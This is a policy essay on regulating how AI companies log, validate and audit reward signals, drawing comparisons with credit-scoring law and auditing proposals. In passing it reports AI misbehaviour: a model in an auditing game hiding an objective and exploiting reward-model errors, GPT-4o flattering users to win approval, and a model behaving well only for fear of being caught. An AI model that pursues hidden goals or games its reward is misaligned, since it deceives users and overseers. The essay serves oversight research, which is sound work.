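Automatic logging is cheap, but honest explanations may be legally risky for a company because a plaintiff could quote them in court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a think tank's summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, which could make their reports franker. A legislature would have to word this protection carefully so that a company could not protect itself from a lawsuit over a fault just by reporting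 it first.

A log full of vague entries such as "adjusted reward weights" would be useless. An auditor could test the records by picking one of the model's behaviors and asking the company to trace it to a reward signal within two weeks. A harmless behavior would be enough for this test, because a company that can't trace one probably couldn't trace a dangerous one either.

### The case for auditors with deep access

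All four duties depend on someone outside the company being able to check its work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that outsiders can't judge a developer's safety claims from public information, because many of the important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. They therefore say auditors should have secure access to non-public material, including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Financial auditors and product testing laboratories already see sensitive information under strict terms.

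The auditing game gives this argument some support, since only the teams with deep access discovered the model's hidden objective.

Brundage and colleagues do not propose rules specifically for reward models, and part of their argument counts against such rules. They warn that auditors can reach the wrong conclusion by studying one component in isolation, because risk also depends on how a company makes decisions, secures its systems and uses its models internally. A reward model could pass every test and still do harm if the company later combined it with another signal. They propose attaching conditions to each audit finding, so that it lapses when an important assumption no longer holds. A reward model's validation might lapse when the developer changes the weights, adds a signal or starts to train a much more capable model.

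They also rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend more on what the company tells them than at higher levels. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor would partly have to trust that an inventory of signals was complete.

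Auditor independence is another weak point. Under the Illinois Senate's version of the audit rule, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Some of their paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from mandatory audits. That is a reason to want evidence from pilot audits on how much they find and what they cost, though it doesn't make the paper's argument wrong.

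### The case for testing behaviour instead

Someone could accept the need for outside scrutiny and still think that regulators should ignore training signals and test behaviour instead. The score used in training harms people only through what the model does, and regulators can test that whether the developer used a reward model, a rubric or a method not yet invented. Conventional reward models are already less central than before, so a law written around them could soon be out of date. Testing behaviour also leaves developers free to train as they like and reveals fewer of their secrets.

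This argument is strong, and current law mostly follows it. A trained model that lies to users should not be released even if its reward signal looks fine, and it would be hard to justify a ban over an odd-looking signal if the model behaves well in thorough tests.

It is hard to decide which behaviours to test, but knowing the reward signals helps. OpenAI did not test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, though it had good reason to, having added a signal based on users' approval. Similarly, a new reward for using tools should prompt a test of whether the model uses them honestly. Knowing the signals also helps when a model behaves well for bad reasons, as when Anthropic's model refused to help hackers because it might get caught.

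A sensible approach would use training signals to choose which tests to run and the model's behaviour to decide whether to release it. For this purpose, the law should define training signals by their function, so that it covers AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks as well as reward models.

Evaluators also need a standard for deciding which behaviour is a fault. Credit law lists the grounds on which lenders may not discriminate, but no comparable list exists of features that a reward must not favour. Chan argues that a specification can serve as a baseline for spotting deviations, and gives the example of OpenAI withdrawing the GPT-4o update because its flattery conflicted with the behaviour the company intended. Validators could also use the specification before training. If it prohibits flattering users and the reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, the developer should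 fix the reward.

### Objections from secrecy, gaming and speed

A detailed description of a company's training signals could be very valuable to competitors, who could use it to skip many of the expensive experiments that reward design requires. Gomez and colleagues point out that giving more people access to unreleased models also makes theft more likely.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to refuse an audit. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The Illinois bill lets a developer restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on its premises. For intervention tests, an auditor could submit answers and receive only scores, without seeing the reward model's weights. IAPS also suggests removing companies' names from some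 reports. That might work for minor incidents, but with so few leading developers, readers could often guess which one was involved.

The objection that developers will game a test applies to every published test. A developer that knows how an auditor measures length bias can remove that bias and leave the others. Models may adapt too, as the model in the auditing game did after learning about reward models' errors from documents. The researchers intended this result, so a few public reports would probably have a much weaker effect. Even so, developers would be wise to keep detailed lists of reward faults out of their training data, and regulators should be cautious about requiring them to publish such lists.

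Companies are likely to object most strongly that the rules would slow releases. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, includes staff resources and release speed among the things that documentation can affect. A long delay could also make users less safe if the new model fixes a fault in the old one. For example, OpenAI needed to act within days when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o. An emergency exception would deal with this if the company validated the change soon afterwards. SR 26-2 allows banks a similar exception for urgent business needs. AI companies might treat every release as urgent, so a regulator should ask how often they use the exception.

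### Why the duties should not all depend on public release

Most existing rules and proposals tie disclosure to the release of a model. California and New York require developers to publish a report when they deploy a model, and Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would do the same. Release is easy to identify, and a company that wants to launch a product has a strong incentive to finish the report.

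The same incentive makes release a bad moment for careful work. Staff are already in a hurry and will rush anything that could delay the launch, and this work often falls to the safety researchers whose time is most valuable. Release is also late for checking training signals, because the reward has already shaped the model and fixing it may mean repeating an expensive training run. By then, employees may have used the model for months, perhaps to write code or to judge the next model's answers. A company might also never release its most capable model, in which case a duty tied to release would not apply to it.

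Regulators could instead require companies to report at fixed intervals, such as every three months, on all the models they are training or using. California and New York already require large developers to send summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A regulator could add a short section on changes to training signals. The EU code is a compromise that calls for new reports on a company's most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed.

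If reports come at fixed intervals, a model could do harm between them, and the results for one model would in effect serve as evidence about the next. Relying on earlier results is reasonable while models improve gradually and developers keep a margin of safety. It is less reasonable if AI systems speed up AI research and each model differs greatly from the last, in which case reports would have to be more frequent.

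The four duties can follow different schedules. Developers should update the inventory and the log whenever a signal changes. Validators should run their quick tests before a large training run and test the trained model before the company relies on it internally. The company could then explain the results in a quarterly report, after its staff have had time to think about them.

### Where the comparison with credit breaks down

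The evidence from lending only partly supports these duties, because AI training lacks some of what makes credit rules work. A refused applicant may know that the bankruptcy cited in the refusal letter belongs to someone else. Nobody has such private knowledge about a reward model's score. The closest equivalent to the applicant is a rater whose choice the reward model contradicts. A developer could show raters the reasons for such scores and ask whether they make sense, but raters have no loan at stake and no legal right to complain.

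Banks can check their credit scores by waiting to see who repays, but the second round of validation for an AI model relies largely on more judgements, which may be wrong in the same way as the first ones.

Finally, the population that a credit score describes usually changes over years, but training can change a language model's answers to suit a reward within a single run. A reward model's validation can therefore be out of date before the run ends, which favours frequent checks during training over a thorough yearly audit like the one in Illinois. Such checks are also easier in AI training than in lending. Developers can pause a run, rewrite an answer and score it again as often as they like, and return to an earlier version of the model if the new one is worse.
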